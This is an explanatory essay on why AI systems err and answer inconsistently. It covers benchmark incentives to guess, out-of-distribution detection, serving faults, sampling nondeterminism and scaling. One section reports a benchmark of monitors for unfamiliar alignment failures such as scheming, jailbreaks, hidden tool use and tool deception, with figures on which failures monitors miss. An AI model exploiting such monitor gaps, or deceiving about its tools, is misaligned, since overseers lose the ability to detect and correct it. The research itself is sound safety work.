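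Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the 2025 version of the paper gave no credit for abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and models, so they end up favouring models that guess. The effect is more direct when a benchmark such as GSM8K is also used for training, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out, because the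 model is then never rewarded for declining to answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns an average of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points, which is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, so answering with 70% confidence loses 0.2 points on average and answering with 80% confidence gains 0.2.

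Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also accuracy, which gives a developer a reason not to adopt it. When the question included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. Without the safeguard, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four scored worse than a program that always abstains.

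However, better incentives only help a model that can usefully estimate its chance of being right and acts on that estimate. Moon's experiments give reason to doubt that small open models do this. Moon tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

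Moon then told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. A model that changed its responses gradually, but around the right thresholds, would have scored about 0.22.

An outside program can apply the threshold instead, releasing an answer only if a recalibrated confidence score is high enough. This beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%, but only after Moon had calibrated the score on the test questions themselves. It did worse than the line at a threshold of 75% when the score was calibrated on one collection of trivia questions and tested on another.

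These results do not refute the argument about incentives, because most of Moon's models had no training under such penalties, and the four larger commercial models did respond to the stakes. But training on the rule did not reliably solve the problem. Moon trained one model on four thresholds, and it answered less often as the threshold rose. It still failed a test that Moon had specified beforehand, mainly because its decisions often departed from the rule. The *Nature* experiment shows that new scoring would reward a safeguard, but not that developers would then produce models that abstain at the right times.

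Pressure to guess also comes from the people who rate answers for use in training. They often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). A new scoring rule for benchmarks would not change that preference.

Some researchers regard hallucination as unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of it on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a database and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and say "I don't know" to all others. Both can be right, because a system can avoid errors by declining to answer. A refund assistant that passed every request to the staff would never make a wrong decision, but it would be no use to the retailer.

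### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector checks whether an input is unfamiliar, not whether the answer is right, so that the system can decline unfamiliar cases or handle them with more care. Researchers often evaluate these detectors with the formula for discrimination, using familiar and unfamiliar inputs in place of right and wrong answers.

The simplest detectors flag an input as unfamiliar when the model's top probability is low. They assume that the model is less confident about unfamiliar inputs, but a shortcut can make it more confident. For example, a classifier that relies on the background may be very confident that a dog on a beach is a camel. A variant trains several copies of the model and flags inputs on which they disagree, which helps only if the copies make different mistakes.

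Other detectors measure distance from the training data. They usually compare the internal numbers that the model computes from an input, here called z, rather than raw pixels or words. One common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, starts by finding the mean μ and covariance Σ of these numbers over the training examples:

distance = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

The covariance measures how much the examples vary in each direction, so a small departure counts for more in a direction where they hardly vary. The method assumes that the internal numbers preserve whatever makes an input unusual, but training may remove differences that didn't matter for the training examples. For example, a refund model that relied on the return label might compute nearly the same numbers for a kettle and a theatre ticket.

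Density models estimate how probable an input is. For text, the usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average of −log p over all tokens (words or word fragments), where p is the probability a language model gave each token. This measure assumes that unfamiliar text is improbable on average, so it may miss a short unusual passage in a long conversation. For example, if −log p is 2 for 495 tokens and 10 for another five, the average is only 2.08, compared with 2 if all 500 tokens had a value of 2. The perplexity rises from 7.4 to 8.0, a difference that ordinary variation between texts can easily hide.

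Every detector needs some assumption of this kind, because its training data contain no examples of what it has to find. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call detection learnable if there is one method whose error approaches the lowest achievable as the number of familiar examples grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration. They prove that no method can do this if the combinations are unrestricted, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, as when a fraudulent claim repeats a genuine one word for word.

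Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detecting unfamiliar inputs can remain impossible even if no input could be both ordinary and unfamiliar. Suppose a detector has seen 10,000 ordinary order values, none of them between £40.10 and £40.20. Future ordinary orders might fall in that gap, or only unfamiliar ones might. The examples are consistent with both possibilities, and more examples would leave smaller gaps with the same problem.

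A minimum distance between the groups solves this problem. If every unfamiliar value is more than 10p away from all possible familiar ones, the detector can accept anything within 10p of an example and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar value, and it will wrongly reject fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri prove a similar result for non-overlapping groups if the probability density of either group changes smoothly enough. However, unless the familiar inputs all lie within a region of known size, a developer may be unable to say in advance how many examples the detector will need. Without such a limit, a supplier might be able to promise that the detector will eventually work, but not that a million past records will be enough.

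Fang and colleagues also find cases where detection can work, such as when images differ clearly from the training images in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. A new kind of refund claim written in familiar words is closer to the difficult cases.

### Testing monitors on unfamiliar failures

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such detectors work on language models. An alignment failure is behaviour contrary to what the developers intended, such as deceiving a user. Developers often use a guard model, a second model that reads a conversation and estimates whether it is unsafe. Commercial guard models have been trained on very large safety datasets, so it is hard to find failures that are new to them. The researchers therefore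 trained their own guard models on about 85,000 labelled conversations and left out several known kinds of failure on purpose.

Their benchmark, MOOD, tests monitors on seven of the excluded kinds: jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), deception about missing software tools, hidden use of tools, insecure code, scheming, extreme flattery, and attempts to control the user. The researchers set each monitor's alarm threshold so that it flagged 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind. They then measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the monitor flagged. The results below are for monitors built on the 9-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2. The last column shows false alarms on harmless conversations in Swahili, which was also absent from the training set.

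| Monitor | Recall, familiar failures | Average recall, unfamiliar failures | False alarms, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 90.8% | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Five guard models | 90.3% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Guard model + perplexity | 91.1% | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard model + Mahalanobis distance | 91.3% | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard model + both | 91.1% | 45.7% | 97.8% |

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of failure. The guard model alone flagged 83% of the controlling conversations and 46% of the jailbreaks, but 3% or less of the two kinds of tool deception and none of the insecure code. No method reached 20% on any of those last three sets. Perplexity helped with flattery, where many words are unusual, but not with tool deception, where only a few are. Using five guard models didn't help because their outputs were highly correlated. The researchers also asked a separate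 model how certain it was that each conversation was acceptable, but this score alone caught only 10% of the unfamiliar failures.

In the Qwen2.5 family, guard models had higher recall as they grew from 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, both alone and combined with detectors. But the best combination at the smallest size did at least as well as the largest guard model alone, so adding a detector helped at least as much as making the guard model about 20 times bigger. Feng and colleagues expect even larger monitors to do better, though they tested none above 32 billion weights.

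More varied training data had a mixed effect. For each kind of failure, the researchers trained one guard model on the original data plus the six other kinds. They compared it with a group of six guard models, each trained on the original data plus one of those kinds. The group counted as catching a conversation if any of the six flagged it. If variety itself helps a model generalise, the single model should do clearly better than the group. It did for hidden tool use and scheming, but the results were similar for most kinds of failure.

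The Swahili results show that the extra recall can come with many false alarms. The distance detector wrongly flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations. Adding just 20 such conversations to its reference data reduced that rate to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. The fix takes little data, but someone has to notice each new kind of harmless input and check it. A retailer with such a detector could face a flood of alarms whenever it launched a product or entered a new country.

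These monitors were small and their training data was deliberately narrow, so commercial monitors may well catch more of these seven failures. The low recall is better evidence of how well monitors catch failures that no developer has yet thought to include in the training data.

### Detectors in automated vehicles

An alarm in a vehicle is useful only if engineers have decided what should happen when it goes off. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes how detectors can support a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The argument applies only within the operating domain, the stated conditions under which the system is allowed to run, so the vehicle needs a way to recognise when it has left that domain.

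A car can also meet unfamiliar inputs without leaving its operating domain. The survey gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its operating domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. A check based on distance from the training data has a reasonable chance of flagging the Chinese sign, but it may miss a sign that was in the training images and was never learned, because the input looks familiar.

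According to the survey, engineers should derive a learned component's safety requirements from the accidents it could contribute to. Once the vehicle is in use, a monitor checks whether the assumptions behind those requirements still hold and records any violations that would invalidate the safety case. The engineers also need a plan for responding to alarms, which covers the immediate action, an assessment of the impact, and the steps to correct the cause. The immediate action is simple for a refund assistant, which can leave the request for staff, but a car on a motorway has to do something safe within seconds.

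## Why can the same request get different answers?

Suppose a customer asks the refund assistant for her money back on a cracked kettle, and it refuses. An hour later she sends the same message, and it approves the refund. One of those decisions must be wrong, but two matching decisions could also both be wrong. Answers can vary because the software chooses outputs at random, the arithmetic depends on how busy the server is, somebody words the request differently, or the supplier changes something.

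### Random choices

A language model computes a score z for every possible next token, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(z_j / T)

Engineers call the setting T the temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 the refund assistant gives "approve" a probability of 70% and "refuse" 30%. If the software samples in those proportions, two identical requests get different decisions 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Halving the temperature squares the odds, so the probability of approval rises to 84% and the chance of two different decisions falls to 26%. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so this request should be approved every time, even if approval is the wrong decision.

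Suppliers often also exclude very unlikely tokens. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Claude models typically sample from the most probable tokens that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability. This prevents some nonsense, but it would leave both "approve" and "refuse" available to the refund assistant.

### Differences at temperature zero

Answers from hosted models still vary at temperature zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant figures computes (1,230 + 4) + 4 as 1,230, because it rounds 1,234 down each time. But it computes 1,230 + (4 + 4) as 1,240, because it rounds 1,238 up.

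A language model can give different answers to the same request because a server processes requests from many customers together in batches. Its software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes, which changes the order of addition and can change the result. The same batch always gives the same results, but a customer can't control how many other people are sending requests at that moment. Another common explanation is that a graphics processor adds numbers in whatever order its many cores finish. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this for language models because the same large matrix multiplication gives exactly the same result every time it runs.

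Most of these rounding differences have no visible effect. But if the two most probable tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can decide which one the software picks, and the model then continues its answer from that token.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so this difference would hardly matter to a reader, though it would matter to an engineer comparing outputs.

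The engineers then rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version took about 60% longer than the standard software, though the engineers had put little effort into making it fast. Different hardware or a new software version can still change the results.

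### Different wording

Even a perfectly repeatable system treats a reworded request as a new input, so a customer who writes "the kettle arrived cracked" can get a different decision from one who writes "my kettle was broken when it got here". *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites two attempts to measure this effect. Errica and colleagues (2025) define sensitivity as how much a model's outputs change between prompts with the same meaning. Romanou and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found that changing a prompt without changing its meaning could reduce accuracy by up to 12%.

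When requests are reworded, the change in accuracy can understate how many decisions change. Suppose the refund assistant is right on 95% of requests in each of two wordings, but never gets the same request wrong in both. The two wordings then lead to opposite decisions on 10% of requests, or 1,000 a month.

The customer's words are also only part of the input, which may include the developer's instructions, worked examples and the earlier conversation. Hägele and colleagues tested models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by repeating each question, swapping the worked examples that came before it, or both. The models changed their answers at least once on a large share of the questions.

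The length of the conversation can also affect the answer. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation into OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. When a session has nearly filled the model's input limit, Codex has the model summarise the conversation and start again from the summary. OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance declined as a session went through more of these summaries. The same request may therefore get a worse answer late in a long session than at the start.

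### Changes by the supplier

A supplier can change the answers to a request without the customer changing anything. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's responses worse. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

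The fault affected some customers more than others. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got many bad answers. The share of misrouted requests also varied by where customers bought access, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

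Another fault occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. A compiler bug could also remove the most probable token from consideration, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, and the first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Such a decline is easy to miss. Suppose the refund assistant answers misrouted requests correctly 85% of the time instead of 95%. If 0.8% of the month's 10,000 requests are misrouted, the retailer gets about eight extra errors. The monthly total of about 500 errors already varies by chance with a standard deviation of 22, so the retailer wouldn't notice eight more. If 16% were misrouted for the whole month, there would be 160 extra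 errors, which the retailer would easily notice if it were counting them.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex in October 2025 and found no single large cause. It measured slightly worse performance on some older hardware, which it then removed. A bug that could make the model switch language mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. A software change had also added two newline characters to the model's input, but OpenAI concluded that these did no harm. Tibo notes that users had connected more tools to Codex over time, so some of the decline they noticed may have come from their own set-ups.

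In spring 2026, the changes were in the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to shorten long waits. It explained this in the product, but reversed the decision on 7 April after users complained. On 26 March, it introduced a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. A bug deleted it on every later turn as well, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive.

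The remaining change was a short instruction to the model, added by Anthropic on 16 April, that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing individual lines from the model's instructions to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop with the new instruction in place, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

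Customers who keep records can look for such changes themselves. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found a shift from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims. Outsiders have no access to the servers, so they cannot fully check the suppliers' explanations.

Many suppliers let a customer pin a model by naming a fixed version in each request instead of taking the latest. Pinning protects the customer from unannounced changes to the weights, but the hardware, the serving software and the instructions that a finished product adds can still change. The 2025 faults affected even people who were requesting the right model. In the 2026 case, customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected. The retailer would therefore have more control if it pinned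 a version and wrote its own instructions. To control the hardware and serving software as well, it would have to run a downloadable model on its own machines.

A pinned version also lasts only until the supplier retires it. The retailer then has to move to another model, and it needs enough notice to rerun its tests before the old version disappears.

### Success on every attempt

To find out whether a system succeeds reliably on the same request, researchers who test agents often use a measure called pass^k, the probability that all of k attempts at a task succeed. If request i succeeds with probability p_i on each independent attempt, then

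pass^k = average over all requests of (p_i)^k

Suppose the refund assistant has a 95% chance of success on every request. Its pass^8, the probability that it succeeds on all eight attempts at the same request, is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. Another assistant always succeeds on 95% of requests and always fails on the other 5%, so its pass^8 is 0.95. Both make about 500 errors a month and have a 66% chance of handling eight different, randomly chosen requests correctly, so their results look different only when somebody repeats a request.

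They also need different remedies. If the first assistant decided each request three times and took the majority decision, its error rate would fall from 5% to about 0.7%, or roughly 73 errors a month. Repetition would not reduce the second assistant's errors, but the retailer could send the kinds of request it gets wrong to staff.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes c. The estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

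C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With nine successes in ten runs, nine of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contain no failures, so the estimate is 9/45, or 0.20. Raising the observed 90% to the eighth power would give 0.43. That method overestimates on average because the success rate is itself an estimate from only ten runs. Both estimates are very noisy for a single task, so testers average over many tasks.

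Pass^k still combines stability with correctness. A task that the system always fails scores 0, although it gets the highest possible score on the consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use.

### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues separate consistent errors from inconsistent ones. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems are more likely to fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically, and they used a standard statistical formula to examine the errors of existing models:

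error = bias² + variance

For a numerical answer, the error is the average squared distance from the correct value. Bias is the distance from the model's average answer to the correct value, and variance is the average squared distance of individual answers from that average. Suppose a customer is owed £40. An assistant that always pays £50 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance, while one that pays £30 half the time and £50 the other half has the same total error, but with no bias and a variance of 100.

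The researchers' main measure, which they call error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the assistant with a 95% chance of success on every request has an error of 0.05, of which 0.0475 is variance, so its variance share is 95%. The assistant that always fails on the same 5% of requests has a variance share of zero. The measure is relative, so a model can make fewer errors than another and still have a higher variance share.

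Statisticians usually study variance by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and varied the random sampling and, on some tests, the worked examples in the prompt. They collected at least 30 samples per question, which gave stable averages over a whole test but not necessarily for individual questions. For multiple-choice questions, they replaced squared distance with a measure of the difference between probability distributions, and other versions of the formula gave similar results.

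They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were GPQA, MMLU (a general-knowledge test), 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and questions about how a model would behave in situations relevant to safety, such as being shut down. For the software repairs, they recorded which automated checks each attempt passed.

Across these tasks, the variance share rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question at that question's median reasoning length. The longer attempts had a considerably higher variance share, although their accuracy was similar. Splitting SWE-bench attempts by number of actions gave a similar result. This rules out differences in difficulty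 between questions as the explanation, but it does not establish that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A model might, for example, reason longer on attempts that have already gone wrong.

The researchers compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights on MMLU and grouped the questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. As model size increased, bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. Larger Gemma 3 models also tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest MMLU questions, but larger Llama 3 models did not.

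Two other results in the paper support the same conclusion. The researchers trained small models, with at most five million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, and the larger models reduced bias faster than variance. In an older survey, people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations, and those that some raters considered more intelligent, others considered less coherent. The survey adds little evidence because it had only 11 raters and recorded their impressions.

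Averaging several answers reduced the inconsistency. The researchers collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so averaging ten answers left about a tenth of the variance of a single answer, while bias stayed the same. Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced the share of error due to variance for every model except Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long attempts.

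Averaging works well for questions because the model can start again each time. An agent often cannot undo an action, so the refund assistant would have to compare its answers before it paid anyone.

The study used tasks with clear right answers, and the researchers believed the models' training objectives suited those tasks. They expect bias to dominate where the training objective is wrong. The refund assistant that relied on the return label would be an example, and averaging would not help it.

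### The use of repeatable answers

If the refund assistant gave repeatable answers, the retailer could investigate a complaint by rerunning the request and seeing the same decision. Engineers could compare outputs before and after a software change, knowing that any difference came from the change. They would also need only one run to learn how the assistant handles a particular test request. With random sampling, a request that fails on 5% of attempts would pass a single test 95% of the time and 30 tests in a row 21% of the time.

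Repeatability would also stop people from resubmitting a false claim until it succeeds. If the assistant approves such a claim 30% of the time, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one approval. The retailer could prevent this without special software by saving its first decision and returning it whenever the same customer sends the same text. But a claimant could get around either safeguard by changing a few words.

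If an assistant samples its answers at random, an honest customer who is wrongly refused might get the right answer by asking again. A repeatable assistant would refuse her every time she sent the same message, so she would need a person to review the decision.

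## Does more compute make learned systems less brittle?

A repeatable answer can still be wrong. Developers have relied heavily on more compute, meaning more arithmetic, to make learned systems right more often. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of examples, so a developer with more of it can build a bigger model, train it on more data, or both. Inference compute is the arithmetic a system does while answering, for example when it reasons for longer or tries several times. Bigger models, more data and more inference compute each reduce different errors.

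### The case for scale

An input is out of distribution only relative to a model's training data, so training on broader data can make unfamiliar inputs familiar. A classifier trained only on pictures of cows on grass may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. A collection of hundreds of millions of web pictures probably includes cows on beaches, in snow and on lorries. This variety also makes the background less useful for predicting the animal, so the model gains less during training by relying on it.

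Models that do better on ordinary tests also tend to do better on shifted data. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht and colleagues, 2019) tested existing models on new photographs, collected by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible. The models lost 11 to 14 percentage points, but those that scored best on the old photographs generally scored best on the new ones. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller and colleagues, 2021) found a similarly close relation for many other datasets and shifts, though a weaker one for some, including tissue images from different hospitals. So if scale raises ordinary accuracy, it should usually raise accuracy under shift too. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 that diverged on pixelated pictures are consistent with this trend, because their ordinary scores were almost identical and so couldn't be used to predict which copies would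 do better.

There is also a theoretical argument for bigger models. A model is smooth if a small change in the input can change its output only a little. Its Lipschitz constant L is the largest possible ratio of output change to input change, so a large L allows abrupt jumps. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a model with p weights that closely fits n noisy examples of d numbers each. They proved that, up to constant factors,

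L ≥ √(nd / p)

A model with a million weights may be able to fit a million examples of 10,000 numbers each, but its L must be at least about 100. The bound falls to 1 only at 10 billion weights. The proof assumes that the inputs are spread across their dimensions in a particular way and that the weights are not extremely large.

The theorem implies that a model too small for its data can't fit that data smoothly. It doesn't imply that a big model will be smooth, because training may still settle on a function with sudden jumps. A smooth function can also be wrong over a wide region. The theorem covers models that fit even the noise in their examples, which large language models generally don't do with their training text.

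The most striking recent evidence that scale helps comes from ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The designers tried to make the rules new to the solver. The best score by an AI model rose from 3% in May 2025 to 95% in September 2026. The later figure comes from OpenAI's own table. People who claimed in 2025 that learned systems could not cope with unfamiliar rules of this kind were wrong about what those systems would soon do.

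It is less clear how much of the rise came from compute. Developers also knew the format, had public puzzles to practise on, and improved training methods and the software around the models. That software can greatly affect scores. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a successor made of interactive games. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's input.

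### Bigger models or more varied data

Researchers who wanted to know whether a model had become more robust, or merely more accurate, developed a measure called effective robustness. Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models and fitted a curve that predicts accuracy on shifted pictures from accuracy on ordinary ones. Then

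effective robustness = accuracy on shifted pictures − accuracy predicted by the curve

Suppose models that score 75% on ordinary pictures typically score 60% on shifted ones. A model that scores 75% on ordinary pictures and 63% on shifted ones has an effective robustness of three points. Another model scores 85% and 72%, as the curve predicts, so its effective robustness is zero. Effective robustness helps to explain an improvement, but a customer who has to use the system on shifted pictures should still prefer the second model, because it is more accurate on them.

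Models of very different sizes and designs stayed close to the curve if they had trained only on ImageNet. Some models with more varied training data rose above it. The best known was OpenAI's CLIP, trained in 2021 on 400 million captioned images from the web. One version matched the 76.2% accuracy of ResNet-101, a standard network, on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings, CLIP classified 72% of photographs correctly and ResNet-101 classified 33%. On sketches, the scores were 60% and 25%.

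CLIP was also a larger model and had learned from captions instead of labels, so this comparison couldn't show what made it more robust. Alex Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested several explanations separately. Most of the gain in effective robustness came from the variety of the training images, and little came from the number of images, the captions or the training method.

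Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) later questioned what the gain meant in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They trained CLIP models on web images after removing drawings and other artistic renderings. The models did much worse on such pictures, so a large part of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise had come from seeing similar ones in training. This supports training on broad data, but it weakens the idea that broad data teaches a model to handle whatever it has not seen. The measure is also hard to apply to current commercial models, because it needs an agreed set of ordinary inputs and the models' makers don't disclose the training data.

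### The long tail of rare cases

If broad data helps mainly by including more kinds of case, its value depends on how many kinds there are and how rare they are. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, worked this out for a very simple learner. Every case belongs to one of infinitely many kinds, and kind i turns up with probability θ_i. The learner memorises the right answer for each kind it has met, and makes an error whenever the next case is of a new kind. For kind i to cause that error, it must be missing from all n past cases, which has probability (1 − θ_i)ⁿ, and must then come next, which has probability θ_i. Adding over all kinds gives

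chance of an error after n cases = sum over all i of θ_i × (1 − θ_i)ⁿ

Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common kind falls as 1/i². The second kind is then a quarter as common as the first, and the tenth is a hundredth as common. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so θ_i = 0.61/i². A kind has probably turned up already if its expected number of appearances, n × θ_i, is above 1. This holds for values of i up to about 0.78 × √n, so after 10,000 cases the learner knows roughly the 78 most common kinds. All the rarer kinds together have a probability of about 0.61 divided by 78, or 0.8%. Replacing the sum with an integral, as Hutter does, allows for rare kinds that turn up early and common ones that turn up late. It changes only the constant:

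chance of an error ≈ 0.69 / √n

The chance that the next case is of a new kind is therefore 0.69% after 10,000 cases and 0.069% after a million. Cutting that chance tenfold takes a hundred times the data, and about 10,000 times the training compute if the developer also enlarges the model in proportion to the data. The retailer with the refund assistant receives 120,000 requests a year, so collecting a hundred times one year's records would take a century, and the retailer would change its products and policies many times in that period.

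How much more data it takes to cut the error tenfold depends heavily on how fast the frequencies fall. Hutter shows that if they fall as 1/i^(α+1), the error falls as 1/n^β, where β = α/(1 + α). A tenfold cut needs 100 times the data if frequencies fall as 1/i², 1,000 times if they fall as 1/i^1.5, and 100 billion times if they fall as 1/i^1.1. But if there are only m kinds and all are equally common, the error shrinks as e^(−n/m), and each further 2.3 × m cases cuts it tenfold. A supplier can therefore gain more by restricting the operating domain to a short list of common request types than by collecting much more data.

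These results depend on strong assumptions. Hutter's learner has unlimited memory, the cases are drawn independently from a fixed mix, and every kind has one correct answer, with no errors in the data. Most importantly, the learner doesn't generalise. A real model can often answer a new kind of request by analogy with old ones, so the chance of meeting a new kind can be much higher than the chance of an error. It can also get familiar kinds wrong, and the formula doesn't count those errors.

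Hutter presents the model as a toy. He built it because researchers had found that the errors of large neural networks fall more slowly than 1/√n as the amount of data, n, grows. The standard theory for models with a fixed number of parameters can't explain this, but a model with infinitely many kinds of case, including a long tail of rare ones, can. Other mechanisms can also produce the same curves. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) compares the memorisation account with one based on kernel regression, a simpler method than deep learning, and describes that method as too limited to explain the success of modern language and vision models. A slow decline in errors is therefore weak evidence that a model is only memorising.

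*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) goes further than Hutter and argues that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on the learner's environment and less on the learner. Errors fall exponentially with experience in a uniform environment, and as a power law in one with a heavy tail of rare situations. The paper calls this claim polemical and cites the psychologist Guthrie, who held that there is no general learning curve because everything depends on the learner's earlier experience. If the claim is right, a better architecture may lower the whole curve but won't remove its long tail.

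The retailer can estimate the size of its own tail without knowing its formula. Suppose its staff sort 10,000 past requests by kind and find 60 that are the only one of their kind. The chance that the next request is of a new kind is then about 60 in 10,000, or 0.6%. Kalai and colleagues' bound for facts such as birthdays also uses the number of things seen exactly once.

Similar arithmetic applies to model size. As Hutter recounts, a developer can approximate a smooth function of d variables by dividing the input space into a grid and storing one value per cell. With m stored values, the error shrinks as 1/m^(1/d), so halving the error in ten dimensions takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many values. No reasonable model can do better without further assumptions about the function. Neural networks do much better than this arithmetic implies, partly because real data usually vary in far fewer ways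 than their number of pixels or words suggests.

### More compute for each answer

Inference compute can help a model use what it learned in training, but it adds nothing to what the model learned. A common method is to generate several answers. Coverage is the share of cases in which at least one of those answers is right. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt, at least one of five attempts will succeed 99.97% of the time.

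High coverage is useful to a programmer who can run each candidate program and keep one that passes the tests. It is much less useful to the retailer, because a refund request has only two possible decisions, and any set of attempts that includes both "approve" and "refuse" has perfect coverage. The variance experiments by Hägele and colleagues suggest that a majority vote helps only with errors that vary between attempts.

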